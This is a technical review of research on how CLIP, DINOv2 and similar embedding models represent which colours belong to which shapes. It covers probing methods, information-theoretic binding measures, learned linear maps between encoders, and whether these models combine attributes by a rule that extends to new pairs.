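A probe on the second coordinate separates the pictures perfectly, and a probe on the third does the same for the captions. But the dot product of either picture with either caption is 4, so the model picks the right caption only at chance. Moving the captions' third coordinate into the second would give each picture a score of 5 with its own caption and 3 with the other.

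Koishigarina and colleagues looked for a linear map that does this for CLIP. They froze both encoders and multiplied the text embedding $t$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image embedding $i$, so the score became $i \cdot At$. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters and starts as the identity. They trained it with CLIP's usual objective, adding captions with swapped colours as wrong answers.

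The map raised accuracy in choosing between the right caption and the swapped one from 0.58 to 0.95 on new CLEVR scenes and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. It also raised the share of CLEVR pictures for which the right caption ranked first among all the captions in the dataset, from 0.36 to 0.93.

On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was 0.20 before the mapping and 0.75 after it. The low initial similarity supports the idea that the two encoders store pairings in different directions. The increase is less informative, since the researchers had trained the mapping to bring image and text embeddings together.

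### Does the map reveal binding or add it?

A linear map cannot separate captions with identical embeddings or compensate for identical image embeddings. The improvement is therefore good evidence that both encoders had recorded the pairings, and it is consistent with the probe results.

CLIP lacked the correspondence between the two records, and the map learned it from the training captions. In the example above, an equally simple map could move the third coordinate into the second with its sign reversed. Each picture would then score higher with the swapped caption. Only the training data determine which version is right. So the map shows that the information was already there, but not that CLIP had matched it correctly. A useful control would be to train a second map on deliberately swapped captions. If it learned them equally well, CLIP's embeddings would not have indicated the correct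 correspondence.

The map may have learned this correspondence pair by pair. When the researchers trained it on Lewis and colleagues' data, it scored 1.3% on scenes with held-out colour–shape pairs. After they reshuffled the data so that every pair occurred in training, it scored 94.3%. As with the fine-tuned models, the first score may be so low partly because the held-out pairs appeared in training only in wrong captions.

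A version of the map trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 0.56 to 0.46. Matching on pairings evidently interfered with recognising single objects, at least in this version.

### Why CLIP does not learn the match

Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training gives the two encoders little reason to align their pairings. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a number on how little. Lo considers a model that learns by comparing the right caption with one wrong caption at a time, and asks how much worse its loss would become if it gave every caption with the same words the same score. The answer is at most

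$$(\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that an ordinary wrong caption happens to contain the same words. If the two add up to one in 10,000, ignoring the pairings costs at most 0.00007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for pure guessing. CLIP compares each caption with a whole batch of others, so the exact figure doesn't carry over, but very few captions on the web have a swapped twin.

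This also explains why the linear map reached 0.95 on CLEVR even without deliberately swapped captions. The two-object scenes have only 192 different combinations, so in a large batch most captions will appear alongside their swapped version by chance. This is rare with photographs. On the attribute test of ARO, a benchmark of photographs with correct and altered captions, a small version of CLIP scored 0.63, the map trained without swapped captions 0.64, and the map trained with them 0.69. On the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a similar benchmark, the scores were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74.

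### Is one vector enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no training could fix the problem, because a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity cannot represent both the basic contents of pictures and which attributes belong to which objects. Their proof begins by showing that the embedding of two objects must be a weighted sum of the embeddings of each. If attributes add up in the same way, swapping them between the objects leaves the embedding unchanged.

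The first step assumes more than the task requires. Kang and colleagues require only that a picture be more similar to the objects it contains than to others, but to derive the sum they assume that its embedding sits at the point most similar to its own objects and least similar to all the rest. An embedding slightly away from that point can still rank the objects correctly, and can also record the pairing. Lo restates the requirements and proves that suitable vectors exist, with as few as $2k$ dimensions for scenes of $k$ objects. Koishigarina and colleagues also fine-tuned all of CLIP on their CLEVR captions, and it then chose the right caption every time with the usual cosine similarity.

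A single vector can therefore hold the pairings in simple scenes, but it may not be the best place to look for them in photographs. Kang and colleagues get better results by comparing every image patch with every word and passing the grid of similarities to a small network. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports large gains from matching patches with words while keeping CLIP-like encoders frozen. Applying a transformer to the whole-image and whole-caption embeddings instead brought little improvement. A transformer is far more flexible than a linear map, so it would probably have done better if those embeddings contained most of the pairings in ordinary photographs.

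## How much binding information is there, and what kind of probe finds it?

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues measure binding in bits instead of accuracy, which lets them estimate what fraction of the pairings in a scene a probe recovers. The linear probes on two-object scenes were nearly perfect, but the paper's main result is that when scenes contain 18 objects, a linear probe on DINOv2's summary token finds almost nothing beyond which colours and shapes are present, while a quadratic probe on the same token finds a good deal about how they are paired.

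### Entropy and two lists of answers

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and $N$ equally likely possibilities have an entropy of $\log_2 N$ bits. The mutual information between an unknown $O$ and an embedding $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $O$:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the embedding and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

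Huang and colleagues describe each scene by two lists of yes-or-no answers. The feature code $F$ lists which attribute values are present anywhere in the scene, and the object code $O$ lists which objects are present. Both are labels for the scene, and the definitions assume nothing about how a model represents it. Binding information is $I(O;Z)$. Since the objects in a scene determine which values it contains, some of this information is only about values. Subtracting that part gives the conditional version:

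$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

Only the conditional version measures binding in the sense of which values belong together. Suppose there are four equally likely scenes: a red cube alone, a blue sphere alone, a red cube with a blue sphere, and a blue cube with a red sphere. $H(O)$ is 2 bits. A bag of concepts identifies the first two scenes but can't tell the last two apart, so half the time it leaves one bit of uncertainty. It therefore has 1.5 bits of "binding information" without recording a single pairing. All 1.5 bits are about which values are present, so the conditional version is zero.

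### Why a probe gives a lower bound

A researcher can work out $H(O)$ from the rules for generating the scenes, but has to estimate $H(O \mid Z)$ with a probe. The probe's cross-entropy loss $L$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer. This loss has two parts:

$$L = H(O \mid Z) + D$$

The first part is the uncertainty that even a perfect probe would have. The second, $D$, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones, and is never negative. If the true odds given an embedding are 50–50, a probe that predicts 50–50 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that predicts 90–10 has a loss of 1.74 bits. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, and $H(O) - L$ is a lower bound on the information in the embedding. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues derived the same bound for probes on language models in *Information-Theoretic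 Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020).

With 64 possible objects, the object code has too many possible values for one classifier to choose among, so Huang and colleagues train a separate probe for each object. Each probe receives the embedding and the correct answers for all earlier objects on the list, and the probes' losses are added to give the loss for the whole list. The earlier answers help because the objects are not independent. For example, if every scene has 18 objects and 18 of the earlier answers are yes, the remaining answers must all be no. Without the earlier answers, the quadratic probe's loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

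### The calculation

The scenes come from a synthetic dataset called ColorShape, with eight colours and eight shapes. For each picture, a program picks six colours and six shapes, then 18 of their 36 combinations, so that every chosen colour and shape occurs at least once. It places the 18 objects at random without overlap.

The test pictures use 131 of the 784 possible choices of colours and shapes, so $H(F) = \log_2 131 = 7.0$ bits. None of these 131 choices occurs in training. Each choice allows 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits and makes $H(O)$ 39.9 bits.

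A linear probe on the summary token of DINOv2-Large had a loss of 34.2 bits, so it found 39.9 − 34.2 = 5.7 bits of binding information. A quadratic probe for the feature code had a loss of 1.6 bits, so 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4 bits of the information in the embedding are about which colours and shapes are present. That leaves 0.3 of the 5.7 bits for how the colours and shapes are paired.

| probe | loss | binding information | beyond features | share of the 32.9 bits |
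|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, summary token | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| quadratic, summary token | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| four-layer network, summary token | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| attention, patch tokens | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The four-layer network has 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe, but its loss is only 1.4 bits lower. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that 19.4 bits is close to the true total, and conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. But 19.4 bits is a lower bound, which can't establish this by itself because a better probe might find more.

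### What the linear probe's 0.3 bits leave out

The conditional figures are not lower bounds, because the calculation adds the feature probe's loss, so a worse feature probe raises the estimate of binding. With the linear feature probe, whose loss was 4.4 bits, the linear figure would be 3.1 bits instead of 0.3. With the four-layer feature probe, it would be zero. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a difference between two such estimates can be negative, although the true quantity cannot. We get a safe lower bound by assuming that the embedding reveals all 7.0 bits about colours and shapes. For the quadratic probe, this bound is 10.9 bits of pairings, which is solid evidence that the summary token records pairings. For the linear probe, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

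A more serious problem is that part of the linear probe's loss has nothing to do with the embedding. The 39.9 bits are the loss of an ideal guesser who never sees the picture but knows exactly how the program builds scenes. A linear probe can't represent all of those rules. If it ignored the picture and gave every object a probability of 18/64, its loss would be about 55 bits. The linear probe's loss without the embedding is therefore somewhere between 39.9 and 55 bits, and the embedding may have reduced it by anything from 5.7 to 21 bits.

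A standard remedy is $\mathcal{V}$-information, which compares the best probe of a given kind with the best probe of the same kind that doesn't receive the embedding. *Conditional probing* (2021) explains how to estimate it from ordinary probe losses. For ColorShape, the missing control is a linear probe that receives only the answers for earlier objects.

The accuracy figures also suggest that the linear probe found more than 0.3 bits. It answered about 82% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who knew which colours and shapes were present could rule out 28 of the 64 objects but would have to guess at random on the other 36, averaging 72%. Keeping track of the earlier answers, like counting cards in a shuffled deck of 18 red and 18 black, would raise the average to about 77%. The linear probe did better than that, so it must have read some of the pairings from the summary token.

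### What a quadratic probe does

The quadratic probe for an object computes the score

$$x^\top W x + b$$

where $x$ is the embedding joined to the earlier answers. It multiplies coordinates in pairs, weights the products with the matrix $W$ and adds them up. A full matrix would need about a million weights per object. The published probes have only 64 times as many parameters as the linear ones, so their matrices must be much more restricted.

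Suppose a probe has to decide whether a scene contains a red cube. Multiplication helps when the embedding records colours and shapes separately but ties both to positions.

| scene | red left | red right | cube left | cube right | red cube? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube left, blue sphere right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| blue sphere left, red cube right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| red sphere left, blue cube right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
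| blue cube left, red sphere right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The first two rows add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two. Any weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has the same total over the "yes" scenes as over the "no" scenes, so no linear probe can classify all four scenes correctly. A quadratic probe can multiply "red left" by "cube left" and "red right" by "cube right", then add the products. The result is 1 for each "yes" scene and 0 for each "no" scene.

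Huang and colleagues tried a version of the probe with this structure. One matrix, $U$, extracts a vector for the object's colour, another, $V$, extracts a vector for its shape, and the score is their dot product plus a constant:

$$(U_{\text{colour}}\,x)\cdot(V_{\text{shape}}\,x) + b$$

The probes for a red square and a red circle share $U$, and the probes for a red square and a blue square share $V$. This version has a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probes and finds 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary ones.

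The researchers take the result to suggest that objects are encoded conjunctively. In the invented example, though, the embedding contains nothing about combinations, and the probe does all the multiplying. If DINOv2's summary token were a clean sum of separate patterns for the 64 objects, or of products of colour and shape vectors, a linear probe could read it. The quadratic probe's large advantage suggests that much of what the token holds is information that must still be combined to bind colour to shape. Position is only one way to link colour and shape. Rescaling inside the network could also distort a linear code in ways that a quadratic probe partly corrects.

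Huang and colleagues also argue that linear probes are likely to fail in general, because separating combinations linearly may take exponentially many dimensions. That could matter for objects with ten attributes, but separating 64 objects takes at most 64 dimensions, and DINOv2-Large has 1,024.

### Looking in the patch tokens

The attention probe in the last row of the first table reads all the patch tokens instead of the summary token. For each object, it computes a query vector from the earlier answers, takes the dot product of the query with each patch token, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the tokens with those weights and applies a quadratic readout to the average. The probe found 36.8 of the 39.9 bits (92%). When the object was in the picture, the largest weight almost always fell on a patch that showed it.

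This probe has an easier task than the others because, once it has picked out a patch that shows a red square, it only has to recognise one object. The result shows that the patch tokens keep the objects separate, but so do the raw pixels, at least when objects don't overlap. Huang and colleagues report no results for pixels or for an untrained network, so we can't tell from the 92% how much DINOv2's training contributed.

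*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports an even larger gap with SigLIP. Each picture contained a target, a small circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 distractors, some with the target's colour and others with its shape. A probe had to name the target's colour and shape. The researchers then swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which kept the counts of colours and shapes the same. The probe got credit only if it was right both before and after the swap. Guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

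A small neural network scored 3.2% on SigLIP's summary vector and 3.5% on the average of its patch tokens. It scored 93.5% when it learned to weight the average, using a single learned query and no information about the target's location. On pictures without distractors, every version was at least 99.6% correct.

Plain averaging obscures binding information mostly because it dilutes changes in the target. SigLIP divides each picture into 729 patches. If changing the target alters four of them, the plain average moves by only 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the average change in those four. Every distractor moves the average too. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that the plain average varied 7 to 15 times as much with the distractors as with the target, while the ratio for the learned average was about 0.3. The probe on the plain average also seemed to be counting shapes across the whole picture,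 since its accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by 28 percentage points when three distractors, rather than one, had the target's shape. A more flexible probe therefore won't help if averaging has already obscured the relevant difference.

The same gap appeared in photographs, though it was smaller. The task was to name the colours of two objects of the same kind in one photograph, such as the upper and lower of two animals. Probes on pooled vectors got both colours right about 4% of the time, compared with 17% for probes that used the question to weight the patches. Even a probe given the correct region reached only 33%, partly because the colour labels are unreliable.

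### Two objects and eighteen

ColorShape differs in several ways from the two-object CLEVR scenes on which linear probes did so well.

| | two-object CLEVR | ColorShape |
|---|---|---|
| objects per scene | 2 | 18 |
| possible objects | 24 | 64 |
| model | CLIP | DINOv2-Large |
| the probe's task | name the colour of a given shape | say whether each possible object is present |
| measure | accuracy | bits |

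The model and the task don't explain the difference on their own. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on a smaller DINOv2 to score all 24 possible objects in two-object CLEVR scenes. A scene counted as correct only if its two objects scored higher than all the others. The probes got 92% of scenes right, and 97% on a version with flat shapes.

The measure explains part of it, as the linear probe's 82% accuracy on ColorShape shows. But getting 82% of such answers right is still far from ranking every object in a scene correctly, so the number of objects probably matters too.

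Uselis and colleagues found that the embedding of a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. For DINOv2 and two-object CLEVR scenes, such sums account for 85% to 88% of the variance. If the sums were exact and the object vectors linearly independent, a linear probe could read any number of objects without error. But for CLIP and the two-animal scenes of PUG:SPARE, sums of separate colour and animal vectors accounted for up to 71% of the variance, and using a vector for each coloured animal raised this only to 84%. The part of the embedding that is specific to the pairings is therefore fairly small. In a scene with 18 objects, errors in the other 17 vectors could easily obscure it. This is a guess, since Uselis and colleagues tested at most three objects, and probing accuracy on CLEVR was still 93% with three.

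Koishigarina and colleagues came closest to testing how the number of objects affects binding when they increased the number from two to ten with CLIP. Accuracy on image embeddings fell, but the scoring also became stricter. Their search task used up to 50 objects, but it had only two kinds of distractor, and counting might be enough to solve it. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of objects. A better one would run linear and quadratic probes on the same model with 2, 4, 8 and 18 objects, and report how many bits each probe saves compared with the same kind of probe without the embedding.

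### Occlusion, variety and the choice of model

Huang and colleagues used the summary token joined to the average of the patch tokens for their other comparisons, so those results are not directly comparable with the ones above. All the percentages here are shares of the conditional binding information.

Lowering the camera in CLEVR scenes with four colours and three shapes made objects hide more of one another. The share of binding information found in DINOv2-Large fell steadily from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. Some of this loss may come from the images rather than the model. In one example, a red cube almost completely covers a grey one, so the picture contains little evidence of the grey cube. Over 40% of the information was missing even with the highest camera, so occlusion is not the main obstacle.

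They also used CLIP to vary the number of colours and shapes in ColorShape from one to seven each. The number of possible pairings grows exponentially, reaching trillions with seven of each. The recovered share declined much more slowly, to 47.7%, so the number of bits recovered kept rising. Because the maximum number of objects also rose, to 24, this experiment can't separate the effect of more colours and shapes from that of more crowded scenes.

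The last comparison covers three models and includes two sets of photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed labels. One set is labelled only for colour and the other for the 20 most common attributes.

| | ColorShape | CLEVR | photographs, colours | photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
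| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

CLIP, which is known for mixing up attributes when it matches pictures with captions, does better than DINOv2 in three of the four columns. This fits the view that much of the confusion arises in the matching. Higher resolution helps most on ColorShape, which has many objects, and hardly at all on CLEVR. The figures for photographs are rougher because estimating the entropy required assuming that objects occur independently, which is false of real scenes.

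### When the probe does the binding

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the tightest bound on the information in the representation. They see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes the answer. They recognise that, taken literally, this makes probing almost pointless. If no two pictures have the same embedding, the embedding determines the picture and therefore contains all the information in it. DINOv2's summary token would then hold all 39.9 bits. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more binding information than the layer before it, so by this measure no layer can contain more than the pixels do.

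The claim that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information only makes sense as a claim about what probes of a certain strength can extract. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) makes the general point that mutual information does not reflect how complicated the relation between a representation and a property is. Likewise, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe may fail even though the information is there in another form.

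Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a principled way to choose a probe's form. They prove that if two models always produce the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final hidden states differ only by an affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a shift). A sensible family of probes should therefore find the same properties before and after such a transformation. If the family also has a limited number of adjustable parameters that enter linearly, the only candidates are polynomials up to some fixed degree, such as linear probes (degree one) or quadratic probes (degree two).

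This makes quadratic probes the natural next step after linear ones, but it doesn't determine what degree to stop at. Oddly, the probes of Huang and colleagues have products and a constant but no linear term. Shifting the embedding would create one, so this family of probes doesn't meet Lee and Kondor's condition. The family also doesn't include every linear probe as a special case, which makes its large advantage over linear probes more striking.

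*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* suggests another criterion, which is to match the probe to the part of the model that would use the information. CLIP scores a caption by the dot product of its embedding with the image embedding. This score is linear in the image embedding, so caption matching cannot directly use pairings that only a quadratic probe can read. The attention layers of a vision-language model multiply vectors derived from different tokens, so a quadratic or attention probe is a more reasonable stand-in for them.

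Any probe needs a baseline from an untrained network. If a quadratic probe found 17.9 bits of binding information in an untrained DINOv2, the probe would be computing the binding itself, using information that any network with that architecture preserves.

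## Does the way attributes are combined extend to new pairs?

A probe can recover which colour belongs to which shape even if the model has memorised every pair separately. For example, an image encoder could assign a random vector to each of CLEVR's 24 combinations of colour and shape, and embed a scene by adding the vectors of its objects. A linear probe could then identify every object in every scene, but nobody could work out the vector for a purple cube from the other 23.

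A compositional encoder would build the vector for each pair using a rule that also works for new pairs. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't have a simple rule of this kind, but that similar models can learn one from suitable data.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Like the imaginary encoder, CLIP approximately adds up one vector per object. Uselis and colleagues estimated the vector for a red cube by averaging the embeddings of all two-object scenes that contain one, so that the other objects roughly cancelled out. On CLEVR, sums of these vectors explained 78% of the variance among CLIP's image embeddings, or 83% with a separate vector for each object in each position. This means 24 vectors, or 48 with positions, account for most of the differences between the 576 ordered pairs of objects that CLEVR allows. For captions, the sums explained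 90% to 92% of the variance.

The sums fit less well in harder scenes, explaining 72% of the variance with three CLEVR objects. The researchers also used an image generator to make 625 pictures of everyday objects, such as a striped mug next to a floral umbrella. The embedding closest to the sum belonged to the right picture 54% of the time. This rose to 81% when the only options were the right picture, one with the patterns swapped and two random ones. The published chance level is 25%, but a bag of concepts could be enough to rule out most random pictures and would score about 50%.

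Linear probes can easily read such sums, but the sums are not evidence of a rule that extends to new pairs, because the imaginary encoder with its 24 random vectors would also fit a sum perfectly.

CLIP's object vectors share some parts. On PUG:SPARE, the photorealistic scenes with two coloured animals, sums of a colour vector and an animal vector explained 83% of the variance among position-specific object vectors, compared with 57% for an untrained encoder. Without separate vectors for each position, the figures were 35% and 25%, so the additive share depends heavily on the estimation method. Either way, the pairing of colour and animal has to be in the remainder that these sums leave out, and the question is whether that remainder follows a rule.

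### Replacing one object with another

If a scene embedding is a sum of object vectors, subtracting one object and adding another should give the embedding of a different scene:

$$\tilde z = z - u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{green cube}}$$

On CLEVR, the real embedding closest to CLIP's edited embedding belonged to the intended scene in practically every case, and a probe classified the new objects correctly 98% of the time. When the object vectors came from single-object images, the closest embedding belonged to the intended scene 97% of the time, and the probe's accuracy was 86%. These results would not be possible if CLIP's embeddings were only bags of concepts.

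These figures cover only scenes whose two objects share neither colour nor shape. When the objects shared one, as with a red cube and a red sphere, the edit led to the intended scene only 38% of the time, and 10% with a larger version of CLIP. Scenes with a shared colour or shape make up five twelfths of all two-object CLEVR scenes.

If the vectors were exact sums, the edits would work equally well in both cases. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the contributions of similar objects overlap and interfere. For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 if a scene contains any red objects, however many, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the red cube's vector from the vector for a red cube and a red sphere then leaves 0 in that coordinate, although the sphere is still red. This would fit the finding that weaker edits, which subtract and add only a fraction of each vector, often worked better in these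 scenes.

### Subtracting the attributes

Another experiment took each scene's embedding, removed the vectors for the scene's attribute values, and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows how often the probes ranked all the values in the scene, or both its objects, above every absent value or object.

| | CLIP, text | CLIP, images | untrained, text | untrained, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
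| values, nothing removed | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| values, after removing values | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| objects, nothing removed | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| objects, after removing values | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| objects, after removing objects | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A probe can recognise a red cube in an embedding from which no probe can read red, because the value vectors are averages. After the subtraction, the remainders of all red objects average roughly zero, as do those of all blue objects, so a linear probe has no general direction for red. The remainders of particular objects can still differ. For example, a red cube might have 1 in one coordinate where a red sphere has −1.

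The method therefore makes it almost certain that the attribute values are lost. It also makes it almost certain that the pairings survive, because it subtracts exactly the same vector from a scene and its twin with swapped colours, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The experiment's new finding is that CLIP's remainders alone are nearly enough to pick out both objects from all the possible ones. The appendix gives somewhat lower figures for images, with a drop from 0.88 to 0.73 on PUG:SPARE and from 0.93 to 0.77 on CLEVR.

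As a control, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the wrong vectors, and accuracy stayed high. They conclude that accuracy falls specifically because of subtracting the right vectors. But they chose the wrong vectors by a fixed rule, such as always subtracting the yellow sphere's vector when the scene contains a red cube. The new probe can then use the subtraction to detect the red cube. In the untrained text encoder, this control raised object accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93, so it evidently adds information. Vectors chosen without regard to the scene's contents would make a better control.

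The untrained encoders give a stronger reason not to treat readable objects as a sign of learned composition. Every scene in PUG:SPARE has a swapped twin, so a bag of concepts could score at most 0.50. An image encoder with random weights scored 0.71, and removing the values lowered this only to 0.66. This is probably because the network processes small parts of the picture before combining them. A patch on the edge of a blue elephant goes through several nonlinear steps, and the result depends jointly on the colour and the outline. Random weights are enough to give each pair a somewhat different vector, much as the imaginary encoder does. Training made the objects far easier to read, but the fact that they can be read at all doesn't show that CLIP learned to combine colours with shapes.

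### Predicting the embedding of a new pair

A more direct test is to predict the embeddings of some pairs from those of others. Uselis and colleagues define a model's binding function as the mapping from the attribute values of the objects in a scene to the scene's embedding. CLIP has one for pictures and one for captions. Every encoder has a binding function, even one that memorises, so the function's complexity is what matters.

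To measure this, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer to predict a model's embeddings. The network received a list of zeros and ones specifying the attribute values of both objects, but not the picture or caption. They trained it on scenes made from 10% to 90% of the possible objects and tested it on scenes made entirely from the rest. They scored each predicted embedding with linear probes trained on real embeddings. If the model combines values by a simple rule, the network should learn that rule and apply it to the held-out objects.

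The table shows the best results over all sizes of network and all shares of training objects.

| | values | objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2, images | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, text | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The network predicted which values the embedding would contain, but not how they would be paired. For image encoders, object accuracy never exceeded 20%. An accuracy of 17% is no better than guessing, because two colours and two shapes make four possible objects, and picking two of the four at random would be right one time in six. Two kinds of predictor based on decision trees did no better than the network.

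The objects were new to the predicting network, though not necessarily to CLIP. The result means that these kinds of predictor can't infer CLIP's embeddings of some pairs from its embeddings of others. A rule that the predictors can't learn would also look like memorisation, and the researchers acknowledge that complexity is always relative to the predictor.

The success with values is consistent with results on photographs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested how well CLIP retrieves pictures of object combinations that were absent from its training data. Performance rose steadily with how often the individual objects had appeared in that data. A bag of concepts is enough for this task, because the model has to recognise which objects are present but not which attribute belongs to which object.

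### Models that learn a rule

Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch to see whether any model of this type can learn a rule. In each pair, one encoder received a scene with up to two objects, and the other received a single value or object. As in CLIP, training raised the cosine similarity between the encoders' outputs for matching inputs. The scenes were sequences of symbols rather than pictures, so the researchers could vary the number of possible objects. The wrong answers in training included objects with swapped values, so training strongly favoured learning the pairings.

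None of the objects in the test scenes appeared in the training scenes. The models had to rank the true objects above objects made by swapping the true objects' attribute values.

| possible objects | share needed in training | number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | 750 |
| 125,000 | 30% to 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

The share of possible objects needed in training fell as the number of possible objects grew, although the absolute number needed rose. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy went from below chance when training included 30% of them to nearly perfect at 40%. The below-chance score suggests that the models had learned to reject unfamiliar objects, perhaps because some of these had appeared in training as wrong answers.

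Recognising single values required much less variety. For objects, the set of 2,500 combinations uses two attributes with 50 values each, so even in the 30% share each value occurs with about 15 partners, while two are enough for exact sums.

When the researchers applied the prediction test to the models that generalised, even small networks predicted the embeddings of held-out objects well. The result also held for image encoders trained from scratch on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, including noisy pictures with overlapping squares. But both attributes in these pictures are colours, and recognising a border is simpler than recognising a shape.

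The contrast with CLIP is striking, but CLIP was tested on much smaller sets of objects. The smallest set on which a model generalised had 400 objects, whereas CLEVR has 24 and PUG:SPARE has 96. With so few examples, the predicting network might miss even a simple rule. One could check this by giving the predicting network only 24 objects from a model known to generalise. The objection is weaker for the captions, which covered at least 100 objects and on which CLIP's text encoder still scored only 0.21.

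Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image domains and tested them on classes that were missing from one domain but present in others. The models generalised only when they had learned shared representations in their intermediate layers.

### Why products extend to new pairs

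Uselis and colleagues next asked what kind of rule the successful models had learned. They fitted three formulas to the embeddings. For scenes in which object $i$ has colour $c_i$ and shape $s_i$, these are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{additive:}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_{c_i}+w_{s_i}\right)\\
\text{per-object product:}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_{c_i}+w_{s_i}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{2} a_{i,c_i}\odot b_{i,s_i}\\
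\text{global product:}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_{c_i}+w_{s_i}\right)+a_{1,c_1}\odot b_{1,s_1}\odot a_{2,c_2}\odot b_{2,s_2}
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vectors $u$ and $w$ are the same for both objects, while $a$ and $b$ depend on whether the object comes first or second in the scene.

An example with one coordinate shows why a product can both bind attributes and generalise to new pairs. Suppose red has the value 2, blue 1, sphere 3 and cube 2, and each object's coordinate is its colour value multiplied by its shape value.

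| | sphere (3) | cube (2) |
|---|---|---|
| red (2) | 6 | 4 |
| blue (1) | 3 | 2 |

If the training data contain no red cubes, the other three entries still determine the missing one, because red is twice blue for every shape, so a red cube is 2 × 2 = 4. The product also distinguishes a red cube and a blue sphere, which add up to 4 + 3 = 7, from a blue cube and a red sphere, which add up to 2 + 6 = 8. An additive code can fill in the missing entry but can't distinguish these scenes, while a table of memorised vectors does the reverse. When the formula contains sums as well as products, it takes more than three pairs to determine a new one, but the principle is the same.

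All three formulas predicted which values a scene contained. The additive formula failed to predict which objects it contained, while the two with products recovered held-out objects. The global product did best, especially when there were many possible objects. It can distinguish two scenes with the same colours and shapes paired differently only because $a$ and $b$ depend on the order of the objects. Otherwise, it would multiply the same four vectors for both scenes and give the same result. The formula therefore links colour and shape by assigning each to a place in the sequence. A picture has no sequence, so an image encoder would have to use something like left and right position instead.

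Across about 500 models, the global product fitted better when the model recognised held-out objects more accurately. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the researchers judged the fit by whether they could recognise the held-out objects in the predicted embeddings. If a model's real embeddings don't distinguish these objects, a formula that imitates them well can't either. But the global product scored close to zero even for CLIP and DINOv2, whose real embeddings do distinguish the objects.

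### From complexity to failed captions

Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses captions because of this complexity. Its image and text encoders learn from pictures and captions of particular attribute pairs. If both encoders combine attributes by the same simple rule, learning to match pictures to captions for familiar pairs also matches them for new ones. If each encoder has a separate vector for every pair, a picture of a purple cube will match the words "purple cube" only if training has brought those two vectors together.

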